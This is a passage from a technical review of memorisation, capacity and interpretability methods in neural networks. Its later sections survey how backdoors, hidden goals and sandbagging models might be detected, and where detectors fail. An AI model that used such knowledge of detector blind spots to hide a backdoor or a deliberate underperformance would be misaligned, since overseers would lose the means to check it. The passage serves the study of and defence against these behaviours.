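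Cheng also trained both kinds of network to memorise synthetic data. The image network stored 1.0 bit per parameter and the forecasting network 1.7. These figures show that the networks could store a substantial amount of random data, but not how much room was left in any checkpoint from the other experiments. They may also be too low, because each comes from a single dataset size. The image labels held about 1.5 bits per parameter in total, so no training method could have produced a much higher figure with that dataset.

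### Losing plasticity without filling up

A network can also lose plasticity while much of its storage is unused. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is negative for every input, its output is always zero, and so are the gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights. Training on similar inputs therefore cannot change these weights. If 400 of a layer's 1,000 units are inactive in this way, the layer has lost much of its ability to learn, even though those units store nothing about the data.

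We can repair an inactive unit without changing what the network computes by giving it new incoming weights that make it respond to some inputs and setting its outgoing weights to zero. The unit still has no effect on the output, but its outgoing weights now have nonzero gradients and can learn. If this restores the network's ability to learn new tasks, stored information did not cause the loss of that ability.

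Large weights can cause a similar problem. A sigmoid unit turns a weighted sum z into a number s between 0 and 1, and its slope is s(1 − s). At z = 1 the slope is about 0.20, but at z = 10 it is about 0.00005. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the gradient used to update them can therefore shrink almost to zero. Even when the slope doesn't shrink, a step of fixed size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion.

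Springer and colleagues list several other explanations for lost plasticity, including the curvature of the loss and a fall in the number of independent patterns in a network's internal activity. Most of this work used small networks or reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, so the causes may differ in language models. Remedies include regularisation and resetting some of the weights. If a remedy restores learning without damaging earlier abilities, the network still had spare capacity but had become hard to train.

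### What an evaluator should compare

Before concluding that a model is full, an evaluator should ask for several comparisons:

- Checkpoints with different amounts of training data but the same learning-rate decay. If their rounding errors are similar, the extra data has not made the weights more fragile.
- Models with the same loss but different peak learning rates. If they differ as much as short and long training runs do, fragility is not good evidence of fullness.
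- Results on old and new tasks over a range of fine-tuning learning rates. A single learning rate may suit one checkpoint and cause unnecessary forgetting in another.
- An untrained network with the same architecture. If it also fails to learn the new task, the task or the training method may be at fault.
- A copy of the trained model with its inactive units reset and any oversized weights reduced, as long as this leaves its earlier abilities intact.
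- The number of new random bits that each checkpoint can store while it continues training on the old data. Without the old data, the model could make room by forgetting.

The last comparison comes closest to measuring spare capacity. Suppose an early checkpoint of a 30-million-parameter model can store 60 million random bits before its loss on the old data rises past a set tolerance. If a later checkpoint can store only 20 million with the same tolerance and training recipe, and resetting inactive units doesn't raise that number, this is good evidence that the model has less spare capacity. The evaluator should also check whether the model has forgotten passages it had memorised, because the average loss might not show this.

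## Separating shared mechanisms from memorised content in the weights

A count of stored bits, or of the random bits a checkpoint can still memorise, is a total for the whole network. It doesn't show whether a particular weight is part of a rule the network applies to thousands of inputs or part of one memorised passage. Finding that out requires dividing the network into parts, and the obvious parts, single units and single weights, work badly.

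The main obstacle is superposition, the overlap between feature directions that Henighan and colleagues found in their toy networks. Each unit then responds to several unrelated features, and each weight helps represent several of them. For example, a layer with two units can represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neither unit represents only one feature, so deleting the first unit erases the first feature but also distorts the other two.

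### How spare directions hide the computation

Even without superposition, the weights can be misleading. Suppose two units always have the same value h, and the next layer adds 100 times the first to −97 times the second. These look like two strong, opposing effects, but the result is only 3h. The weights (3, 0) or (1.5, 1.5) would give the same result. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount never changes the output, so it is a degenerate direction. If we describe the layer by the sum and the difference of the two units, the difference is always zero, so we can ignore its weight and keep a single weight of 1.5 on the sum.

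Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using this idea to make networks easier to read. They identify three sources of degenerate directions:

- **Dependent activations.** Some of a layer's activations (the values its units take) are combinations of others, as in the example above.
- **Dependent gradients.** Later layers respond only to certain combinations of a layer's outputs. If only the sum of two outputs matters, the network can move any amount from one to the other.
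- **Matching ReLUs.** Two ReLU units are active on exactly the same inputs. On those inputs they behave like a linear layer, so many different weights into and out of them give the same result.

The Interaction Basis, their proposed remedy for the first two, describes each layer in coordinates that don't depend on these arbitrary choices. They expect the parts of the network to interact more sparsely in these coordinates and offer some evidence for this.

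They also define an effective parameter count as twice a modified LLC. The modified version uses changes in the network's outputs instead of its training loss, as the local volume does, and keeps the tolerance ε above zero so that small differences can count as noise. For a single weight w with loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the count is about 0.5 at ε = 0.01, where the w⁴ term dominates, but 1 at ε = 10⁻⁸. Choosing the tolerance is an open problem.

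Removing degenerate directions can't undo superposition, because overlapping features need not make a layer's activations dependent. It also doesn't identify memorised content. A direction that stores one passage isn't degenerate, since changing it ruins the model's recall of that passage, but it affects so few inputs that it looks nearly degenerate when the loss is averaged over a large dataset.

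### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use this difference to look for memorised content. Their method removes low-curvature directions, although earlier studies had linked memorised examples to high curvature. A linear model shows why the method is compatible with those earlier findings.

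Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples. It has one shared weight, whose input is 1 in every example, and a private weight for each example, whose input is 5 for that example and 0 for all the others. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature of an example's loss along a weight is the square of that weight's input. On one example's own loss, its private weight has a curvature of 25 and the shared weight has a curvature of 1. Averaged over all 1,000 examples, the shared weight's curvature is still 1, but each private weight's is 0.025, so the average loss is 40 times flatter along a private weight than along the shared one.

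Averaging dilutes the private directions, because each example contributes a squared quantity. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling, but squared quantities can't be negative, so they can't cancel.

However, if one example is repeated so that it makes up 100 of the 1,000, its private weight has an average curvature of 2.5, higher than the shared weight's. A method that removes flat directions would then keep this memorised example.

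A general rule can also be mistaken for memorisation. Suppose a weight implements a correct general rule that only one example in the dataset needs. If the weight's input is 5 on that example and 0 on all others, its average curvature is 0.025, the same as for a memorised example. Average curvature measures how often examples depend on a direction and how sensitive they are to it, so it can be the same for a rarely needed rule and a stored answer.

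### Ranking and removing components

For a weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a full table of curvatures would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse published in 2015 and which needs only two tables of a million entries each. The procedure for one weight matrix W is:

1. Run the network on a large sample of ordinary data. For the language model, this was about 20 million tokens.
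2. At each position, record the activations a going into the matrix and the gradient g of the loss with respect to its outputs.
3. Average the products aaᵀ to get the activation covariance A, and the products ggᵀ to get the gradient covariance G.
4. Find the eigenvectors of both. These are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures the average squared size of the activations or gradients along it.
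5. Pair every gradient direction uᵢ with every activation direction vⱼ. The curvature of the pair is approximately λᵢμⱼ, the product of their eigenvalues.
6. Calculate how much of each pair the matrix contains, which is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
7. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.
8. Convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

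For example, if the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for the gradients and 9 and 1 for the activations, the four pairs have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The largest is 72% of the total, so a target of 60% keeps only that pair, and a target of 90% keeps the largest two.

Multiplying the eigenvalues gives the exact curvature if the sizes of the activations and gradients are unrelated, which is only roughly true. The ranking also ignores Cᵢⱼ, the coefficient of each pair in the matrix. In a quadratic approximation, removing a pair raises the loss by ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², where λᵢμⱼ is the curvature. The method would therefore remove a pair with a curvature of 1 and a coefficient of 2 before one with a curvature of 4 and a coefficient of 0.1, even though removing the first raises the loss by 2 and removing the second raises it by only 0.02.

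### Activations on memorised and ordinary data

Merullo and colleagues applied this to the open language model OLMo-2 7B. To find memorised passages, they looked for training text in which the model correctly predicted all 48 tokens following a 64-token prompt. (One part of the paper reverses these lengths.) They also trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, with random labels for 10% of the images.

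They first compared how strongly memorised and ordinary data activate different directions. At the input to layer 22 of the language model, memorised passages had 23.1% higher activation than ordinary text along the flattest half of the directions, while ordinary text had 26% higher activation along the top 10% by curvature. Both kinds of text activated both groups of directions, so the difference was one of degree.

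Some of this difference might come from the kind of text. The top directions are partly those along which ordinary text has large activations, so any unusual text is likely to have relatively more activation elsewhere. Many of the memorised passages printed in the paper are website boilerplate and computer code. Unmemorised passages in the same style would be a better comparison.

This problem doesn't arise in the image network, because the pictures with random labels are otherwise ordinary. In the network's last layer, pictures with true labels had more than twice as much activation along the top 10% of directions as those with random labels. Training with more weight decay usually widened the separation.

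### Recitation before and after the edit

In the language model, Merullo and colleagues edited two of the feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They compared this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet, an existing unlearning method, trains on examples of memorised and ordinary text to choose which individual weights to switch off. The other keeps only the strongest patterns from singular value decomposition, as in low-rank compression.

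The table below gives the share of passages the model could still reproduce exactly. The quotations are well-known historical ones, and none of the methods used them for training or tuning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| OLMo-2 7B | Web passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
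|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The curvature edit worked much better than BalancedSubnet on the quotations, which suggests that it affects something many memorised passages share. It doesn't need a list of passages to remove, although Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

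The curvature edit made the 7B model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, leaving it only slightly better than the unedited 1B model from the same family, which has a perplexity of 23.19. BalancedSubnet kept the ranking of the most likely next tokens closer to the original model's, and in the 1B model it gave a lower perplexity, at 25.41 compared with 26.53 for the curvature edit. However, it often made the model respond to memorised prompts with nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over.

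In the 7B model, the singular value edit did about as well as the curvature edit without measuring curvature. In the 1B model, the curvature edit was clearly better on quotations, leaving 27.7% compared with 39.6% for the singular value edit. There is therefore modest evidence that curvature is the right way to rank directions in language models.

The image network provides stronger evidence. Before editing, it gave the memorised random label for 81.6% of the mislabelled pictures and the true label for only 10.5%. After editing the first and last layers, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The singular value edit removed just as many random labels but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new pictures (67.8%). Damage alone would not make the network classify the mislabelled pictures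 correctly, so it must have already contained general rules that applied to them, which the memorised labels had overridden.

Sample outputs from the edited language model are consistent with the toy example about repetition. The model could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution, which many documents quote, but when given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, it wrongly placed the Dursleys' house in London. These are only two samples, and nobody counted how often each text occurred in the training data.

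### Facts and arithmetic suffer too

If flat directions held only memorised passages, removing them would leave other abilities intact. Merullo and colleagues found that the damage varied widely:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
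| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, it fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. The edited model could evidently still use a fact given in the prompt, but was worse at retrieving one from its weights.

Accuracy fell less on common facts than on rare ones. It barely changed for questions such as which city is the largest in a country, but fell by 78% of its original level for questions about companies' chief executives. Dilution predicts this, since fewer tokens rely on each rare fact. The frequency ranking is approximate because it came from an earlier model with different training data.

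Arithmetic is harder to explain. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the edited model's score fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original model and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

The model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may do arithmetic with a precise general mechanism that it rarely needs for its text. The division networks of Song and Ye used a few waves to answer thousands of problems. A similar mechanism in a language model would have a low average curvature if the model needed it for only one token in 10,000. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish these explanations. One test would be to recalculate the covariances on text with much more arithmetic. Mechanisms used for many sums should then move up the ranking, while each memorised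 sum would remain rare.

The edit also had mixed effects on logical reasoning. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on a test that involves counting objects, but rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on true/false expressions. The paper's example of a corrected true/false answer still contains a mistake. The edited model evaluates "False or not True" as true, then reaches the right answer by combining this with a second expression.

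These results are evidence against the idea that a model has separate parts for memory and reasoning. Recalling a chief executive's name, adding three numbers and reciting a web page all depend partly on flat directions, though only reciting the web page is verbatim memorisation. The ranking seems to run from widely used to rarely used computation. Memorised passages are at the rarely used end, but so are some facts and possibly some general skills.

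### Whether a memorised passage has a location

A successful edit doesn't show where a passage was stored. BalancedSubnet switched off a small share of the language model's individual weights, the curvature edit changed directions in layers 23 to 25, and the singular value edit changed layer 21, yet each stopped almost all recitation of the web passages. If producing a passage takes a sequence of steps through many layers, disrupting any one of them will stop it, even if the others remain in place.

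Small error rates are also enough to disrupt exact recitation. If an edited model gets each token right 93% of the time, independently of the others, it will recite all 48 tokens in only 3% of cases. The curvature edit caused more than occasional errors, since on average 70% of the tokens in a passage would have needed correcting. But some of those errors may have followed from one early mistake, because the model continues from its own output.

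Merullo and colleagues conclude that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely through the network, which they say agrees with earlier work by Hase and colleagues and by Karamolegkou and colleagues. The spread isn't uniform, though, since they found that the directions most associated with recitation were easier to separate in some layers than in others. In the image network, editing the first and last layers together worked best.

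The edit evidently left some of the information in the model, and they don't claim that it erases passages. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. With BalancedSubnet, it rose from 4.6 to 9.8.

The curvature method also can't give each feature its own direction when features are in superposition. Its activation directions are perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than the matrix has inputs.

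### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of simpler components. There can be more components than the weight matrix has dimensions, but they are chosen so that each input needs only a few. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) derives this aim from minimum description length. With C components, naming one that an input needs takes log₂ C bits, and describing it takes α bits per unit of its rank. The best decomposition minimises the total bits for the components each input needs, averaged over inputs.

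With 10,000 components of rank one and α = 8, an input that uses 200 of them requires 200 × (13.3 + 8), or about 4,300 bits. Using all of them would require over 200,000. The value of α determines how finely the network is split into components. If α is zero, complexity adds no bits, and the solution with the fewest bits is a single component that contains the entire network. The number of bits therefore depends on the researcher's choice of α and doesn't measure how much the network has stored.

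The method in that paper, attribution-based parameter decomposition, makes each component as large as the whole network, so 100 components take 100 times the memory. It also needs the researcher to guess in advance how many components each input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a cheaper method:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, and allow more of them than the matrix's rank.
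2. For each input, have a small extra network predict the importance g of every component, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential).
3. Multiply each component by a random number between its g and 1. An essential component stays intact, while an unnecessary one may shrink by any amount or vanish.
4. Train the components and the importance predictions together, so that the altered network gives the same output as the original, the components add up to the original weights, and the importances are as small as possible.

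A network that compresses five features into two hidden numbers shows what the method should find. Its first weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction for one feature. Singular value decomposition describes this rank-two matrix with two components, and most inputs need both. Parameter decomposition can use five components, one for each column. If only the first feature is present, the other four columns multiply zeros, so the network needs only one component. Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to toy models of this kind, where they knew the true components, and report that it recovered them in every model. In two harder toy models, it succeeded where the earlier method struggled.

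The method must try removing unnecessary components in every combination. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so the method has to treat both as important.

Without this requirement, a decomposition could itself be a lookup table. It could have one component for each training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example and is marked as unnecessary for all the others. Every output would be correct, but the components would reveal nothing about how the network works. Random removal detects this, because some of these components stay active on examples they weren't made for and corrupt the outputs.

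### A language model in ten thousand components

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. This version, VPD, adds a search for the combination of removals that does the most damage. It also penalises components that many inputs use, because two unrelated computations can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix.

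Decomposing the 24 matrices outside the embedding table gave 9,972 active components, of which 205 were needed for an average token. The decomposition therefore describes each token's computation concisely, but not the whole model. Each component takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to store, so the full set takes between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million in the original matrices.

The quality of the reconstruction depends on how many components remain:

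| What remains | Loss on new text | Share of training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the components that VPD marks as needed, the network performs about as well as the full network did after 12% of its training. The remaining 88% of training lowered the loss by only 0.23, but the network may have learned much of its rare and specific content then, including memorised text.

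The search for damaging combinations revealed a more serious failure. After 20 steps, removing supposedly unneeded components changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps, the figure was 25, so the output barely resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete resistance to such searches, because a search can add up many tiny effects that would never matter together in practice. But they expect better methods to get much closer to it, and they don't know how much resistance is enough.

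The components seem to correspond to recognisable functions. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u,v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Removing two components reduces this to 0.046, and the model predicts other closing symbols instead. These components fit the definition of a shared mechanism because the model uses them for many texts with brackets.

The full computation involved many more than those two components. The smallest set the researchers found that produced the prediction with everything else removed had 14 components. That set failed when they allowed damaging combinations of the other components back in, and a set that withstood this needed 158. Studies that remove everything else can therefore greatly underestimate how much of a network a prediction relies on.

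Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether they could change the model's behaviour by editing a component. They altered one that was active at the start of emoticons, so that the model completed them as surprised faces. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed other text less than the edit did. The researchers chose emoticons because a few of the model's components dealt almost exclusively with them, so most other behaviours would probably be harder to edit.

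To separate shared mechanisms from memorised content, we could count how many different inputs need each component. VPD makes this possible, but memorised passages would be easy to miss in the published decomposition. It counts a component as active only if its average importance exceeds one in a million, so a component that is essential for only five tokens in every ten million would not count. A passage also needs no component of its own, because about 200 of the 10,000 components are in use at each token, and an unusual combination of common ones could be enough to produce it.

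The method in Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* is better suited to rare content. It extracts only the components that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else to one large catch-all component. In a four-layer transformer, extracting the part that deals with CSS, the code that styles web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. In a 12-layer transformer, they report removing memorised sequences and replacing them with others, with negligible effects on other inputs.

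If so, one can control a particular passage precisely even when its storage is spread over many weights, but this doesn't prove that the passage has been erased. A stricter test would be to retrain the edited model briefly on unrelated text and then prompt it for the passage again, since Merullo and colleagues expect memorised text to resurface after further training.

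## Judging whether a complexity measurement reveals hidden behaviour

An evaluator has to know which memorised passage to look for in order to remove it. Someone who suspects that a model contains an unwanted rule or goal often doesn't know what it is or which inputs bring it out. A complexity measurement of the whole network would be valuable if it could indicate a problem without that knowledge. However, some arguments imply that an unwanted goal should raise the measured complexity, and others imply that it should lower it.

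### Whether a hidden goal costs extra bits

A hidden rule might take extra bits to encode because it adds content to the model. Suppose a model translates documents correctly, except that it inserts a false date whenever a certain name appears. It has to contain everything that a model without this rule contains, plus the rule itself, so its description should be longer and its local volume smaller.

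A goal is different because it can replace many separate rules. Suppose training rewards 500 kinds of behaviour, and storing a rule for each takes 1,000 bits, or 500,000 bits in total. If a planning procedure and a goal together take 200,000 bits and produce the same behaviour in training, pressure towards simplicity favours them, even if the goal leads to bad behaviour outside training. The unwanted goal would then lower the measured complexity.

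In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger connects this idea to double descent. Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, larger ones generalise better. He attributes this to SGD's preference for simple functions and infers that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones, apart from the random detail in their weights. He also regards learned optimisers (networks that search for ways to achieve a goal) as simple, compressed policies, so training could still favour them in larger models. In an earlier post, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, he says that a preference for simplicity could favour goals simpler than the intended one.

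Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that double descent may not occur in most realistic settings. He also expects powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterised, with far more data than they can fit perfectly, so the argument wouldn't apply to them. This is already true of the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention, whose training text far exceeds its capacity. Another commenter pointed out that double descent disappears if training ends when validation performance stops improving.

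John Maxwell objected in the comments on Hubinger's post that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. Penalising large weights only makes a function smoother, and quantisation only shortens its description. In the two-weight example of double descent, extra weights help because they allow an exact fit with smaller weights, which doesn't require a shorter rule. Even if SGD favours compressible functions, the ones it finds need not be optimisers.

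An algorithm can be short as a program but long when written in weights. A search program, for example, is short because it repeats one step many times. In a plain feed-forward network, each weight acts only once per input, so 20 repetitions need 20 copies of the step in successive layers. If the step takes 1,000 bits, the program takes little more than that, but the copies take 20,000 bits because training has to set each one separately. A compression program that recognised the copies could still describe the network briefly, whereas a local volume measurement would include all 20.

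A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so a layer's output never returns to that layer within a single pass. The objection is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning, because each new token passes through the same weights and can build on earlier results.

### A network trained to fail on held-out pictures

Scherlis and Belrose compared the local volumes of two image networks with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10. For the other, the "poisoned" network, they added a loss term that encouraged poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss but generalised worse.

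By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, so its behaviour took more bits to specify. This was true on 1,024 validation pictures and on clean training pictures, where the two networks behaved alike. The difference could therefore be measured without the pictures on which the poisoned network had learned to fail. One possible reason is that failing on some pictures while succeeding on similar ones requires more precise weights, so small changes to the weights also disturb the correct predictions.

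But for much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the validation and poison sets began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the extra term initially slowed learning on all the data, which also slowed the fall in volume. An evaluator who compared the networks too early and treated the smaller volume as suspicious would have flagged the ordinary network.

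The experiment is evidence that poor generalisation can reduce local volume, although it compares only one network of each kind and the variation between seeds isn't reported. It doesn't show that local volume can detect a specific hidden behaviour, because the extra training affected many ordinary pictures and the damage was already visible in the validation results. A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger, so it can leave ordinary performance almost intact.

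Clean data may not reveal a backdoor, because weights that matter only when the trigger is present don't need to be precise for clean inputs. The poisoned network was also compared with a matching ordinary network, and without that comparison a small volume could equally come from overfitting or mislabelled data. Scherlis and Belrose present detecting backdoors and scheming as a hope for future work.

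### Ten thousand bits in a billion

Suppose a hidden rule takes 10,000 bits and the whole model takes a billion, which is close to the local-volume estimate for Pythia 31M. The rule then changes the total by one part in 100,000. Those 10,000 bits correspond to about 3,000 orders of magnitude in volume. Scherlis and Belrose report that their individual samples vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so this variation could easily hide the rule's effect.

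An idealised calculation assumes that the KL divergence rises quadratically, the model has 31 million weights, and the standard deviation of the curvatures equals their mean. Under these assumptions, single estimates along random directions have a standard deviation of about 5,700 bits. A typical estimate also overstates the description length by roughly 10 million bits, and taking more samples barely reduces this error. The formula in the paper's appendix gives a much larger standard deviation, but it appears to contain an extra factor of N.

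Subtracting the estimate for a matched reference model helps because most of the error is common to both models and cancels. But the match has to be very close. If each estimate is about 10 million bits too high and the two errors differ by 0.1%, the comparison is wrong by 10,000 bits, which is as large as the rule itself. The reference should therefore have the same architecture, data and training schedule, and ideally the same initial weights.

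An evaluator who suspects that fine-tuning introduced a hidden behaviour can limit the measurement to what fine-tuning added. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends prequential coding for this purpose because it does not require encoding the model's weights. If fine-tuning teaches the model 200,000 bits of new material, a 10,000-bit rule is 5% of the total. However, this method requires the fine-tuning data, and an evaluator who has that data can also search it for suspicious examples.

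A narrower test distribution can also make the signal larger. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring local volume on one kind of input, such as maths problems, so that only the weights relevant to those inputs matter. If a million bits are enough to specify the model's behaviour on a chosen topic, the rule makes up 1% of them. This works only if the rule affects the model's behaviour on the test inputs. The method is most useful when the evaluator can guess the topic but not the exact trigger.

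### Measurements on planted behaviours

Curvature, a related measure, has given mixed results in tests on models with known backdoors. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), planting a backdoor in a simple classifier of handwritten digits barely increased the highest curvature with respect to the weights, but increased curvature with respect to the input pixels much more. The paper also cites Hong and colleagues, who wrote backdoors directly into the weights and avoided the sharp curvature that others had associated with backdoors.

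*Assimilation Matters* (2025) examined models that connect pictures with text. It optimised an input feature for each model, then mapped how the loss changed around that feature. The loss surface was smooth and symmetrical in backdoored models but irregular in ordinary ones, so an unusually smooth surface can indicate a backdoor.

A single curvature measurement can also miss problems that appear only after several changes to the weights. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) change the weights in a few small steps, using random batches of training data, and record how sharp the loss is after each step. Sharpness stays stable if the network starts in a wide flat region and rises if the region is narrow. This measure flagged backdoored and overfitted models that both test accuracy and ordinary sharpness had missed. Because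 it flags both kinds, a flag alone doesn't show whether a model is backdoored or overfitted.

Looking at individual inputs avoids the problem of finding a small difference in a large total. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, sample weights around a trained network as in LLC estimation, but use the samples to compare inputs:

1. Collect a small set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally.
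2. Sample many slightly different versions of the weights.
3. For every version, record the loss on each trusted input and on the input under test. For the test input, use the original model's own answer as the label.
4. Calculate how strongly the loss on the test input rises and falls with the losses on the trusted inputs.
5. Flag the input if the correlation is low.

If ordinary inputs depend on one group of weights and a backdoor depends on another, changing the first group moves the ordinary losses together but barely changes the loss on a triggered input. The triggered input's loss therefore correlates weakly with the ordinary losses. In language models, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

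Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to use directions that are flat on clean data, because changes along sharp directions would damage normal performance. But Merullo and colleagues found that rare facts and some arithmetic also rely on fairly flat directions. The method could therefore flag a legitimate but rarely used ability if the trusted inputs don't cover it. It also needs an input that activates the backdoor, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it beforehand.

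Comparing a fine-tuned model with clean reference models can reveal a backdoor before anyone finds its trigger, but small differences in training can cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) set its detection threshold at the highest score among a separate set of clean models. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above that threshold. Rescaling every model's weight changes to the same typical size reduced the false alarms from two of six clean models to none, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) also compares a suspect model with a pool of reference models, which the auditor can train by knowing the data and the training recipe.

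Adding random noise to a model's weights can reveal some hidden behaviour without a reference model. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) studied models that deliberately underperformed, either because a prompt told them to or because training had locked their abilities behind a password. A little noise often raised their scores, but never when the password was present. No single noise level worked for every model and test. The method depends on the hidden rule being easier to disrupt than the ability it suppresses, so its success is weak evidence of how many bits the rule takes.

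### Interpretable features in random networks

Evaluators can also search a network's features for an unwanted mechanism, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. A language model then writes an explanation for each direction, based on texts that activate it, and an automatic test scores how well the explanation predicts where else the direction is active.

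Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, the automated explanations of SAE features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance when each appearance of a token got a new random vector, so they depended on the regularities of the text. For example, a direction that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain, and a random network can have one because it gives that word the same initial vector every time.

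Other results show that trained and random networks can sometimes be told apart. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, who found that the scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and the gap was also larger in their own smaller models than in their largest. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that language differs from chess because rare words already correspond to concepts, whereas useful ideas in chess need not be rare.

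Heap and colleagues also found a measure that distinguishes trained language models from random ones. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. The trained models therefore contained more abstract features, but the average explanation score didn't reveal them.

A similar problem is that SAEs can score about as well as fully trained ones even when parts of them are kept at or near their random starting values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For making targeted changes to a model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

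They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, and almost all of those recovered were among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. SAEs are therefore likely to miss a rule that activates only on a rare trigger.

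SAE results also vary with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 directions on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared 30% of their features. Failing to find a suspicious feature with one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't contain it.

### Controls for an evaluator

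An unusual complexity reading needs comparison with networks that don't contain the suspected behaviour. Each control tests a different innocent explanation:

| Control | What a similar reading would suggest |
|---|---|
| Untrained networks with the same architecture | The reading comes from the architecture or the random weights |
| Networks trained on random labels | Memorisation alone can produce the reading |
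| Clean networks with several different seeds | The suspect is within the normal range |
| Clean networks at the same training loss | The reading reflects how far training has progressed |

The untrained controls should include both freshly initialised networks and networks whose random weights match the trained weights in size. Heap and colleagues found that the size-matched networks resembled trained networks more closely on SAE measures than freshly initialised ones did, so using only freshly initialised networks may make the comparison too easy.

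The number of reference models, each trained from a different seed, limits how strong the evidence can be. If a clean suspect and 19 clean references come from the same training process, the suspect has a 1 in 20 chance of the highest reading. An evaluator who flags suspects with the highest reading should expect about ten false alarms across 200 clean models. The references also have to match the suspect's learning rate and other training settings, or their readings will show the wrong range of variation.

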